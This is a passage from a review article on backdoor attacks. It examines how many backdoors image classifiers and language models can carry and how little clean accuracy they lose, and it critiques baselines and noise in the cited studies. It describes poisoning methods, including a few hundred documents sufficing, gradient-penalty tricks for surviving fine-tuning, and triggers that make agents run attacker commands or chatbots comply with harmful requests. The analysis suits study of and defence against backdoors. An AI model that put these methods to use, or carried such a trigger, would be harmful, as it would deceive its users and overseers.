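Careful optimisation may matter more when the backdoor task is hard. Adding or multiplying two digits is harder than giving every triggered picture the same label, and in that experiment balancing the gradients kept clean accuracy 1.56 points higher than equal weights did. However, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report only one accuracy for each method, so it isn't clear how much of the difference would remain across repeated runs.

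## Experiments with several backdoors in one network

Most of the networks described so far carried one backdoor, and none carried more than a handful. If the accuracy loss is small because a network has spare capacity, adding more backdoors should eventually exhaust that capacity and lower clean accuracy. In learning theory, a model class with memorization capacity k can carry k backdoors at once. Researchers have tried from two to 6,000 triggers, but they don't all count the same thing.

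### What counts as an independent backdoor

If an attacker uses ten triggers that all lead to the same target class, the network has to learn ten patterns but only one output, and it can treat similar patterns as one. If each trigger has its own target, the network also has to tell the triggers apart. An attacker can instead generate many triggers from a code in which each pattern encodes a class. The network may then learn the code itself, so a thousand triggers could amount to one rule. In an N-to-one backdoor, the backdoor activates only when all N patterns appear together, so they form a single rule by design.

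For measuring capacity, it makes sense to call two backdoors independent if poisoned examples of one don't help the network learn the other. Unrelated triggers with separate targets come closest to this.

Even a single backdoor can respond to many patterns. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, put backdoors into image classifiers with four known attacks and then looked for other small changes to a picture that had the same effect. They first measured how the original trigger shifts the network's internal features, on average:

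d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Here μ_trig and μ_clean are the average feature vectors at one layer for pictures with and without the trigger. An alternative trigger is a different change to the picture that moves the features in direction d and produces the target class. Alternative triggers worked more than 90% of the time, even on networks where a defence had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance.

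The number of patterns that set off a backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how many rules the network has learned. But small, carefully computed changes can push almost any classifier, with or without a backdoor, towards a chosen class. An ordinary search for such changes found alternative triggers about as successfully, so only these triggers' alignment with d suggests that they use the backdoor.

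### Ten triggers in one training set

Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, put ten triggers into the CIFAR-10 training data at once, including versions of BadNets, Blended and WaNet. Each trigger appeared in a separate tenth of the poisoned images. In one version of the data all triggers shared a target class, in another each poisoned image got the label of the class after its true one, and in a third the targets were random. The researchers trained two convolutional networks and two vision transformers on each version and averaged the results.

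The reported results include no accuracy for a network without a backdoor. At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.2%, only 100 training images are poisoned, so those networks can serve as an approximate baseline. Their clean accuracy averages 95.87% across the three versions. At a 10% rate the average is 95.37%, so ten backdoors appear to lower clean accuracy by about half a percentage point. Each average covers twelve networks, so the random seed is unlikely to explain the difference.

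In BackdoorBench, a single backdoor at the same 10% poisoning rate lowered PreAct-ResNet18's accuracy by 0.4 to 2.6 points when the attack changed labels. The networks and training differ, but dividing the poisoned examples among ten triggers doesn't seem to lower clean accuracy more than using one trigger.

Two of the ten triggers, a BadNets checkerboard and a slightly altered version of it, interfered with each other. At the 10% rate, both worked almost every time when they shared a target. With random targets, the original reached its target on 52% of pictures and the altered version on 42%. These add up to about 93%, as one would expect if the networks usually failed to distinguish the two patterns and output one of the two targets. The other eight triggers all stayed above 88%.

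Interference was stronger when Li and colleagues added the triggers one after another, training the same network further each time. The success rate of a single-pixel trigger fell from 92% to 41% when they added the next trigger, then to 2% when they added another. The BadNets trigger's success rate had fallen to 45%, but it returned to 100% when they added a different trigger with similar pixels, so those two backdoors were clearly not independent.

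In another experiment, researchers blended four triggers into one pattern. The network responded to the blend at least 90% of the time. It also responded to two of the component triggers when each was shown alone, 53% and 21% of the time. A combined trigger can therefore also create weaker backdoors that respond to its parts.

Other experiments found that backdoors can weaken or strengthen each other. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) found that each attacker's success rate shrinks as more attackers poison the same data. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024), a single-pixel trigger failed completely on German road signs when used alone, but worked more than 90% of the time alongside other attacks. Clean accuracy fell only slightly. Triggers may help or hinder each other depending on whether similar-looking ones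 share a target, as with the two checkerboards.

### A trigger for every class

*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) reports that earlier attacks with several targets were limited to three or four target classes. One of these one-to-N attacks used different intensities of the same trigger, and another used the three colour channels of a picture. The Marksman attack, which builds on LIRA, lets the attacker choose any class as the target. The attacker trains the classifier together with a generator, which takes a picture and a target class and produces a trigger for that pair.

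For comparison, Doan and colleagues extended three older attacks by giving every class its own fixed trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, using one patch for each of the 200 classes at a 10% poisoning rate lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, but the attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, no better than guessing. At a 50% rate, it succeeded 95% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points. Marksman succeeded 99.9% of the time at both rates and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 and 0.2 points respectively. Tiny ImageNet's usual test set has 10,000 images, too few for a single comparison to detect a drop much below 1.4 points at this level of accuracy.

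The 5.2-point loss may come from a shortage of clean training data rather than from having 200 backdoors, because half the training examples carry a trigger and a false label. The comparison includes no network with a single patch at the same poisoning rate, so it can't separate the two causes. Across datasets, the loss from patches doesn't grow with the number of triggers. It is 5.8 points with CIFAR-10's ten classes, 5.1 with 43 road signs and 5.2 with Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. Marksman may avoid this shortage because its training algorithm draws clean examples from the whole training set.

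Marksman's advantage is harder to judge on CIFAR-10, because its accuracy and drop add up to a baseline of 94.8%, while those of the three older attacks add up to 94.0%. Against the lower baseline, Marksman would show a small gain in accuracy.

It is also unclear how many rules a Marksman network has to learn. Doan and colleagues conjecture that the generator's triggers resemble adversarial perturbations, the small input changes that fool ordinary classifiers. If so, the triggers partly exploit features that the classifier already uses to recognize each class.

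Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, inserted backdoors for all 1,000 ImageNet classes by poisoning only the data. Their trigger patches are grids of 30 squares. In the main attack, each class's grid encodes features that distinguish it from other classes, so similar classes get similar grids. In a simpler version, each class gets a grid of randomly coloured squares.

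Another of their experiments amounts to a test of independence. They put one poisoned picture in each of 100 classes and varied the amount of poison in the other 900. With the shared code, the success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to over 70% as that amount increased. With random grids, poison in the other classes made no difference. By the definition above, only the random grids give independent backdoors.

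With eight poisoned pictures per class, or 0.62% of the data, the random grids worked 100% of the time. That network carried 1,000 independent backdoors and scored 69.43% on clean pictures, compared with 68.49% for the network trained on clean data. This result is the strongest on how many backdoors a classifier can carry, though it comes from one run.

The gain is probably not real, because the baseline looks unusually low. All twelve poisoned networks beat it, including six in which the attack almost never worked. Those six make a better baseline. Their clean-task accuracy averages 68.9%, compared with 69.1% for the six with working backdoors. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.7, so a loss of half a point or more is unlikely.

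*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later also used relationships between the classes, to make nearly invisible triggers for all 1,000 of them. It reports success rates of up to 91.3%, poisoning rates as low as 0.16% and no loss of benign accuracy.

### Nine triggers in a text encoder

A text encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and users adapt the encoder to their own tasks by training it further. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses BERT, an encoder with 110 million weights. Each trigger is a word or phrase that makes BERT produce a fixed representation, whatever the rest of the text means. On clean text, the training penalises any difference between BERT's representations and those of a frozen copy of the original encoder.

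Shen and colleagues usually inserted nine triggers, using 20,000 poisoned texts per trigger and 100,000 clean texts in total, so 64% of the examples were poisoned. They then trained the encoder on 8,000 clean examples of a task, as a user would. On Amazon reviews, three encoders with nine triggers each scored 94.20%, 94.60% and 94.65% on clean text. They describe the accuracy of their nine-trigger encoders as comparable to a clean encoder's, but show the comparison only in a plot. They measured accuracy on 2,000 texts, so a single comparison can't reliably detect a drop below about 1.4 points.

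The encoder that scored 94.20% had ordinary words as triggers, including "the", which appears about 40,000 times in the 8,000 training reviews. Clean accuracy stayed high because BERT responded only when the word appeared often enough. During the attack, the researchers inserted each trigger five times per text.

They also compared backdoored and clean encoders on nine datasets covering sentiment, abusive language and spam. Again, the results appear only in a plot, which shows similar accuracies but no exact numbers. The paper describes each backdoored encoder as having one trigger in one passage and five in another, so the comparison is little help in judging how accuracy changes with the number of triggers. The user's training on clean text may also have repaired some of the damage before accuracy was measured.

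There are also more triggers than distinct outcomes. On a two-class task such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, nine triggers can lead to only two outputs. On a nine-class task, eight triggers reached 68% of the classes on average, and 16 triggers reached 82%.

### How close the experiments came to a ceiling

The table compares the main results. The accuracy drops for Li and colleagues are measured from the stand-in baseline of 95.87%. Schneider and colleagues used larger versions of ImageNet for experiments with 2,000 or more classes.

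| Study | Task | Backdoors | Poisoning rate | Clean-accuracy drop (points) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 triggers, one target | 10% | 0.2 | 98.5 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 triggers, random targets | 10% | 0.6 | 86.4 |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 triggers, random targets | 1% | 0.3 | 65.7 |
| Doan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 patches, 10 targets | 10% | 0.7 | 48.7 |
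| Doan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10 patches, 10 targets | 50% | 5.8 | 99.0 |
| Doan and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 200 patches, 200 targets | 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Doan and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | 200 patches, 200 targets | 50% | 5.2 | 95.1 |
| Doan and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | Marksman, 200 targets | 10% | 0.4 | 99.9 |
| Schneider and colleagues | ImageNet | Shared code, 1,000 targets | 0.16% | −0.45 | 80.1 |
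| Schneider and colleagues | ImageNet | 1,000 random grids | 0.62% | −0.94 | 100 |
| Schneider and colleagues | 2,000 classes | 2,000 random grids | 0.40% | Not given | 99.98 |
| Schneider and colleagues | 4,000 classes | 4,000 random grids | 0.22% | Not given | 0.03 |
| Schneider and colleagues | 6,000 classes | Shared code, 6,000 targets | 0.15% | Not given | 47.3 |
| Shen and colleagues | Amazon reviews | 9 common words, 2 classes | 64% | No baseline figure | 3.0 insertions needed on average |

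In these experiments, triggers usually fail or interfere with each other before clean accuracy falls much. The patches on Tiny ImageNet failed at a 10% rate while clean accuracy barely changed, and the two checkerboards interfered with each other in networks that had lost only about half a point of clean accuracy. The large losses occurred when half the training data was poisoned.

The number of poisoned pictures per trigger explains the sudden failure of the random grids at 4,000 classes better than a limit on how many triggers a network can learn. Schneider and colleagues used 12,000 poisoned pictures regardless of the number of classes, which gives six per trigger with 2,000 classes and three with 4,000. On the 1,000-class task, five per trigger gave a success rate of only 2%, while eight gave 100%. A trigger therefore seems to need about six to eight pictures, and doubling the number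 of triggers to 2,000 didn't raise that requirement. The networks learned the random grids only late in training, once they had begun to overfit, so a user who stopped training earlier could have prevented these backdoors.

The shared code came closer to a limit. With two poisoned pictures per class and a nearly constant poisoning rate, its success rate fell from 80% with 1,000 classes to 47% with 6,000. The triggers may be the cause, since Schneider and colleagues note that 30 squares are too few to give even 1,000 classes clearly distinct codes. The larger task also used a different network, which may have contributed to the drop.

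A thousand arbitrary targets take only about 10,000 bits to specify (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits each), which is little for a network with more than 11 million weights, such as the ResNet18 used for the 1,000-class task. To find how many backdoors a network can hold before its clean accuracy falls, researchers would have to keep adding independent ones, with enough poison for each, and compare the result with networks that have the same amount of poison but only one trigger. Schneider and colleagues tested the most backdoors, but they list clean accuracies only for the 1,000-class task, so the effect of 2,000 working backdoors on clean accuracy is unknown.

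## Language models trained from scratch on poisoned text

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token of text that comes mostly from the web. An attacker who publishes poisoned text online may get it into the training data. To measure how much a backdoor inserted at this stage lowers clean-task accuracy, researchers can train a second model on the same text without the poison, using the same schedule from start to finish. This is the fairest baseline available, but it is expensive, and researchers tend to train few such models or none.

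### Twins on the same hundred billion tokens

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) trained poisoned and clean models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. The attacker supplied 0.1% of the poisoned models' tokens. One of the backdoors made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input, and it remained after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

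To check clean behaviour, they gave the models ordinary requests without the trigger and used another language model to measure the perplexity of the answers. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity exceeded 100, which roughly means that model gave the average token a probability below 1%. The poisoned and clean models were indistinguishable by this measure.

This measure is too coarse to support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the attack doesn't affect general capabilities. If the perplexity of a model's answers rose from 10 to 50, its writing would be much worse, but the count might not change. The measure also doesn't detect answers that are fluent but wrong.

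Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used benchmarks, which are better suited to the question. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with up to 0.1% poison, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor makes the agent run a command the attacker chose. After pre-training, the poisoned models' average over five benchmarks was within one point of the clean model's at every size. At 4 billion weights, the poisoned average was 58.5% and the clean model's was 58.3%.

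The poisoned figure averages twelve models (two triggers, two kinds of poison and three random seeds), but there is only one clean model of each size. If accuracy varies between runs with standard deviation s, the standard error of the difference is

s × √(1/12 + 1) ≈ 1.04s

compared with 1.41s for one model of each kind. The eleven extra poisoned models therefore reduce the noise by only about a quarter. Training six clean models and seven poisoned ones would have cost the same and brought it down to 0.56s.

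The average also mixes strong backdoors with weak ones. With the more effective kind of poison, the final 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts for one trigger, but on only 10.5% for the other. If only the strong backdoors lowered accuracy, averaging them with the weak ones would hide part of the loss. Accuracy on WinoGrande, one of the five benchmarks, was also near chance, so a one-point loss on each of the other four would lower the average by only 0.8 points.

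After the agent training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models chose the right first token of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Neither difference suggests that poisoning reduced accuracy.

### Benchmarks that cannot show a loss

A dataset's owner can also use a backdoor to find out whether someone has trained a model on the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poison a dataset so that a model trained on it learns to answer secret nonsense prompts with secret responses of one, five or ten tokens. The secret prompts and responses never appear in the training data, and the model learns them from other texts that have a similar effect on its weights. The owner only checks whether the secret tokens are among the model's most likely predictions,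 which is a weaker requirement than having the model output them.

They trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, and report no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on standard benchmarks. The table gives the results for the largest model. The last column shows how far accuracy would fall if the poisoned model lost a tenth of its advantage over random guessing.

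| Benchmark | Answer options | Benign model (%) | Three poisoned models (%) | A tenth of the advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 64.4 | 63.5 to 64.4 | 3.9 |
| PIQA | 2 | 69.8 | 68.2 to 70.5 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 36.5 | 36.1 to 36.4 | 1.2 |
| ARC | 4 | 28.7 | 27.8 to 29.9 | 0.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 25.2 | 24.8 to 26.4 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 4 | 24.5 | 24.4 to 25.6 | None |

MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. All the models in this study score about that, so their scores would stay near 25% however much knowledge the backdoor destroyed. Bouaziz and colleagues reasonably attribute the low scores to the short training, but with scores this close to chance, the MMLU results can't count as evidence that the backdoor is harmless.

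The same goes for OpenBookQA and very nearly for ARC, the harder half of a set of school science questions. To see why, suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among c options. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/c

With c = 4 and an accuracy of 28.7%, k is about 5%. If the backdoor removed a tenth of that knowledge, accuracy would fall by 0.4 points. ARC's standard test set has 1,172 questions, so a single unpaired comparison can only detect a difference of about 3.7 points or more.

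ARC-Easy is more informative because its 2,376 questions are enough to detect a difference of about 2.7 points, and losing a tenth of the advantage over guessing would lower accuracy by 3.9 points. The largest drop at this size was 0.9 points, so a loss of around 3.9 points is unlikely.

A smaller loss remains possible. On ARC-Easy, PIQA and HellaSwag, the poisoned models' average was below the benign model's in eight of the nine comparisons (three benchmarks at three model sizes), by 0.3 points overall. Chance seems the likelier explanation, because there was so little poison and only one benign model per size. A benign model that happened to score slightly high would produce this pattern on all three benchmarks at once.

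### A few hundred documents

The three studies above set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. The trigger was again meant to make the models produce gibberish.

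The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

These are the largest models in this group of studies, but they offer little evidence about how much backdoors reduce clean-task performance, because all 72 were poisoned. Souly and colleagues measured clean behaviour by the perplexity of text that a model generated without the trigger. They subtracted this from the perplexity of its text with the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. In the successful runs, the increase exceeded 200.

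That comparison shows that the gibberish depends on the trigger, but not whether the poison made the model worse in general, since both texts come from the same model. The models with 100 poisoned documents could have served as nearly clean controls, because their backdoors didn't work and each configuration had three seeds. Comparing their benchmark scores with those of the models with 500 poisoned documents would have taken little extra work.

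The study does compare benchmarks for one model poisoned late in pre-training. Souly and colleagues started from a published checkpoint of the open model Pythia-6.9B, at step 142,000 of 143,000. They trained it on five batches of poisoned text, which taught it to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The baseline was the original model.

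Across eight benchmarks, the differences ranged from a loss of 1.0 points to a gain of 0.6 and averaged a loss of 0.04. This comparison is probably more sensitive than one between models trained separately, because the two models share all but the last 1,000 training steps and most of the variation between seeds should cancel. The one-point loss was on LogiQA, a set of four-option logic puzzles on which both models score below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers re-tested the unpoisoned model on LogiQA, its score differed from the published one by 1.5 points, which is more than the loss.

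Another of their experiments shows that, without a twin for comparison, accuracy lost to fine-tuning can look like an effect of the backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chatbot, on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Its score on ARC-Easy fell from 95% to 75%, but the score of a twin fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples fell to 50%. The fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, and part of the drop came from the models no longer answering with a letter. The researchers tested only one model of each kind, on 100 questions, so the 25-point lead is probably not a general benefit of poisoning. They suggest that the poisoned model did better because its training data were more varied.

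### Perplexity at four poisoning rates

Perplexity avoids the problem of guessing because it counts every token in a test text and has no chance-level floor. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, report perplexity at four poisoning rates. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. They trained one with 139 million weights on either WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

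They compared plain data poisoning with ShadowMask, their own attack, which also changes the training process. One backdoor produces a sentence telling a model to ignore its instructions, and the other produces a command that deletes files. The table gives generative perplexity, measured with GPT-2 Large on text that the tested model wrote without a trigger. The attack success rate, in per cent, is in brackets.

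| Training text and backdoor | Attack | Clean reference | 0.1% poison | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, sentence | ShadowMask | 11.74 | 12.17 (79) | 12.77 (100) | 12.62 (100) | 12.54 (100) |
| WikiText-103, sentence | Data poisoning | 11.74 | 14.85 (0) | 14.83 (63) | 14.27 (93) | 14.23 (91) |
| WikiText-103, command | ShadowMask | 11.74 | 12.74 (99) | 12.17 (100) | 12.39 (96) | 12.11 (100) |
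| WikiText-103, command | Data poisoning | 11.74 | 12.51 (9) | 12.84 (84) | 14.12 (83) | 14.97 (97) |
| OpenWebText, sentence | ShadowMask | 11.25 | 12.39 (100) | 12.64 (100) | 12.28 (100) | 12.65 (100) |
| OpenWebText, sentence | Data poisoning | 11.25 | 13.39 (0) | 12.85 (93) | 12.39 (72) | 13.13 (86) |
| OpenWebText, command | ShadowMask | 11.25 | 12.40 (100) | 12.84 (100) | 13.33 (93) | 13.78 (100) |
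| OpenWebText, command | Data poisoning | 11.25 | 12.64 (0) | 12.85 (69) | 14.12 (77) | 14.97 (98) |

Perplexities are easier to compare as average losses per token. Since perplexity is the exponential of that loss, a rise from P₁ to P₂ means an extra loss of ln(P₂/P₁), measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For a rise from 11.74 to 12.0,

ln(12.0 / 11.74) ≈ 0.022 nats per token

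so the typical token gets a probability about 2% lower. Measured in this way, the losses in the table range from 0.03 to 0.29 nats.

All 32 poisoned models perform worse than their clean references, but this is not strong evidence that backdoors reduce performance, because the clean models trained for longer. The poisoned models trained for 75,000 steps, while the clean ones trained for 100,000 steps on WikiText-103 and 200,000 on OpenWebText. Perplexity can also worsen without a working backdoor. In the first row of the data-poisoning results, the model with the worst perplexity, 14.85, is the one whose backdoor never worked.

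The figures are also noisy, since each comes from only 128 generated texts. In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues scored what appears to be the same OpenWebText model and got a perplexity of 11.77 instead of 12.65, a difference of 0.07 nats. Changing the number of steps the model takes to fill in its text moved perplexity in that experiment from 22.25 to 10.71, far more than any backdoor did. Two entries for data poisoning, 14.12 and 14.97, are the same for both training texts, which may be a copying error.

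Validation perplexity, which measures how well the model itself predicts real text, gives a clearer result. On OpenWebText, both models trained with 0.1% of the data poisoned had a perplexity of 7.14 and no working backdoor, so they can serve as baselines in place of the missing clean models trained the same way. At a 2.5% poisoning rate, the backdoors worked 86% and 98% of the time, and perplexity was almost the same, at 7.17 and 7.13. The official clean reference model has a perplexity of 6.42. Its loss is 0.11 nats lower than that of the baselines, probably because it was trained longer.

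By the same standard, ShadowMask at 2.5% did not raise loss with one backdoor and raised it by 0.05 nats with the other. On WikiText-103, increasing the data poisoning rate from 0.1% to 2.5% raised loss by 0.04 nats with the sentence backdoor and did not raise it with the command backdoor. But the two stand-ins on WikiText-103 differ by 0.07 nats, so the 0.04-nat increase could be variation between runs.

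The study has a properly matched baseline in one experiment, which fine-tunes LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a much larger model of the same type. An automatic judge passed 85.3% of the model's answers after clean fine-tuning and 82.0% after backdoor fine-tuning. This 3.3-point drop is smaller than the roughly six points needed for statistical significance in an unpaired comparison with 256 questions.

### Why average perplexity hardly registers rare inputs

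Perplexity suits the search for slight damage across all text. Damage confined to rare inputs is another matter. If a backdoor raises the loss by Δ nats on a share q of the test tokens and changes nothing elsewhere, then

rise in average loss = q × Δ

Suppose that a test text contained triggered gibberish as often as the training data for the 13-billion-weight model of Souly and colleagues did, so that q is 0.0000016. Suppose also that the loss on those tokens rose by 10 nats, about the increase when a model goes from predicting normally to guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens. The average loss would rise by 0.000016 nats, and a perplexity of 11.74 would become 11.7402. For the perplexity to reach 12.0, the loss would have to rise by 10 nats on about one token in 450.

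Clean test text contains no triggers, so the average does not include the backdoor's intended effect. The loss of clean-task accuracy depends on whether the model also makes mistakes on unusual clean inputs, which barely affect the average. In an attack that uses no trigger, Zhang and colleagues poisoned models with false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. The models then preferred the false answers to ordinary questions about those subjects. A user who asked about the two states would get a wrong answer, but such questions make up so little of any general test that the average would hardly change.

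A backdoor is most likely to do unintended harm on inputs that resemble the trigger, which are just as rare. In the German-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues tested such inputs separately, using phrases similar but not identical to the trigger. Immediately after training on the poisoned batches, the models still answered ordinary English prompts in English, but they sometimes switched to German when given the similar phrases. Further training on clean text mostly stopped this.

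## Language models given a backdoor after pre-training

Most people who adapt a language model start with one that somebody else pre-trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. An attacker can add a backdoor during fine-tuning, through reinforcement learning, or by editing the weights directly. These methods cost far less than pre-training, so researchers can test many more models. However, fine-tuning changes a model's test scores even when the examples contain no poison, which complicates these tests.

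### Separating the backdoor from the fine-tuning

Suppose a model's accuracy is A_original before fine-tuning, A_benign after fine-tuning on clean examples, and A_backdoored after the same fine-tuning with a backdoor added. Then

A_original − A_backdoored = (A_original − A_benign) + (A_benign − A_backdoored)

The first bracket is the effect of fine-tuning, and only the second is the clean-accuracy drop. In the ARC-Easy test of Souly and colleagues, for example, fine-tuning alone lowered accuracy by 45 points, but the backdoored model scored 25 points higher than the model fine-tuned without a backdoor, so the overall fall was 20 points.

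Comparing a backdoored model with the original model can also hide a loss in accuracy. If benign fine-tuning would have raised accuracy by two points and the backdoored model gains only one, the comparison shows an improvement, even though the model is one point less accurate than it would have been with benign fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues avoided both errors by fine-tuning a second copy of LLaDA-8B-Instruct on clean data. Text-classifier researchers usually have a cleanly fine-tuned copy too, because a classifier has to be fine-tuned before it can do its task. The two recent chatbot studies discussed below instead compare their backdoored models with the original.

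### Text classifiers

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenBackdoor, a toolkit that runs 12 attacks on text classifiers under the same conditions. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify the film-review sentences in SST-2, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. The triggers were a rare word, a whole sentence, a grammatical structure and a biblical style of writing.

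A baseline model trained on unpoisoned data scored 91.10%. Other baselines were trained only on the data left after removing every poisoned example, so they had as few clean examples as the backdoored model.

| Trigger | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Drop from unpoisoned training (points) | Drop from training with the poison removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100 | 91.21 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
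| Sentence | 100 | 91.16 | −0.06 | −0.83 |
| Grammatical structure | 86 | 90.77 | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Writing style | 77 | 90.34 | 0.76 | −0.66 |

None of these differences can be distinguished from noise. The SST-2 test set has 1,821 sentences, so a single unpaired comparison can only detect a drop of about 1.9 points or more. The four models trained with the poison removed should perform almost identically, but their accuracies differ by up to 1.15 points.

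On AG's News, a set of news articles in four topics, clean accuracy was 94.24% without poison, 90.63% with the grammatical trigger and 90.17% with the style trigger. These drops of about four points are well outside the noise of a test with 7,600 articles. But the second baseline, models trained with the poison removed, scored only 91.17% and 91.08%, so the backdoor can explain only 0.5 and 0.9 points of the drops, and the rest must have come from something else.

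### Training a backdoor to survive fine-tuning

Users may fine-tune a backdoored model after an attacker releases it. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) observed in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* that training on poisoned data may reduce the model's later accuracy on clean data, and that fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor. Their method, RIPPLe, adds a penalty that discourages conflict between the poisoned training and the fine-tuning.

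Let θ be the model's weights, L_backdoor the loss on triggered examples and L_tune the loss that the user will minimise. One small fine-tuning step of size η changes the backdoor loss by about

−η ∇L_backdoor(θ) · ∇L_tune(θ)

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, their inner product is positive and the step strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the step weakens it. RIPPLe therefore minimises

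L_backdoor(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_backdoor(θ) · ∇L_tune(θ))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero whenever the gradients don't conflict. The attacker doesn't need the user's own data to estimate the second gradient, because a dataset from a different domain can be a good enough substitute.

The penalty was meant to preserve the backdoor, but it should also help preserve clean accuracy. A small gradient step on either the backdoor loss or the user's loss changes the other in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, so while the gradients don't conflict, neither kind of training undoes the other. This holds only for small steps near the current weights, so it may not hold throughout fine-tuning, which takes thousands of steps.

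Cui and colleagues tested RIPPLES, a fuller version of this method, along with five other attacks that release fine-tuned models. On SST-2, RIPPLES scored 91.10%, the same as their unpoisoned model, and its backdoor always worked. The other five ranged from 89.35% to 91.87%. TrojanLM, which inserts generated sentences as triggers, scored lowest, but even its 1.75-point drop is within the noise. Shen and colleagues' encoders, fine-tuned on the same task, averaged 90.42% over five runs.

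In a second test, the attacker trained each model on IMDB, a larger set of film reviews, and the user then fine-tuned it on clean SST-2 data. All six models scored between 91.27% and 91.98%, slightly above the 91.10% baseline. This doesn't show that the backdoors helped, because these models had also trained on thousands of additional film reviews. A fair baseline would have trained on the same reviews without poison.

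When the attacker used SST-2 and the user fine-tuned on IMDB, five of the six models scored 92% to 94%, but the sixth, which had a backdoor called LWP, scored 85.58%. With 25,000 test reviews, that gap is far too large to be sampling noise. But the LWP model's clean fine-tuning used a step size five times as large as the others', which could explain the whole gap.

### A reward-trained backdoor in two chatbots

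Chatbots allow a wider range of attacks. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for models that generate text, covers attacks that poison data, poison weights, manipulate a model's internal activations or target its step-by-step reasoning. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the benchmark's main findings were that such attacks generally work and that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them. Neither finding is about how much clean performance a model loses.

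In *BI-GRPO*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make two chatbots comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They measured the loss in clean-task accuracy on MMLU, the four-option exam on which the small pre-trained models of Bouaziz and colleagues scored at about chance.

| MMLU accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
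|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.1 | 47.2 |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 73.6 | 47.1 |
| Backdoored, trigger added | 73.6 | 46.3 |

Ji and colleagues call these losses negligible. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so an unpaired comparison can detect a drop of about one point for Qwen and 1.2 points for Llama. Both models lost less than that when the trigger was absent. But each backdoored model probably gets mostly the same questions right as the original, because it is a slightly altered copy. If their scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.9, Miller's formula for paired comparisons would lower the detectable drop to about 0.3 points. Qwen's half-point loss would then be detectable, though still small. Checking this would require each model's result on every question.

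The small loss is somewhat surprising, because nothing in the training rewarded exam knowledge. The rewards depended only on answers to harmful requests, and Ji and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. An image classifier trained from scratch without a clean-accuracy term would never learn its main task. A chatbot already has its general abilities when the backdoor training starts and only has to retain them, which is easier when that training is brief. Ji and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and very small training steps.

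The table still doesn't isolate the backdoor's effect. For that, Ji and colleagues would have needed a model that went through the same training but was rewarded for refusing harmful requests with or without the trigger.

### Biased answers at four poisoning rates

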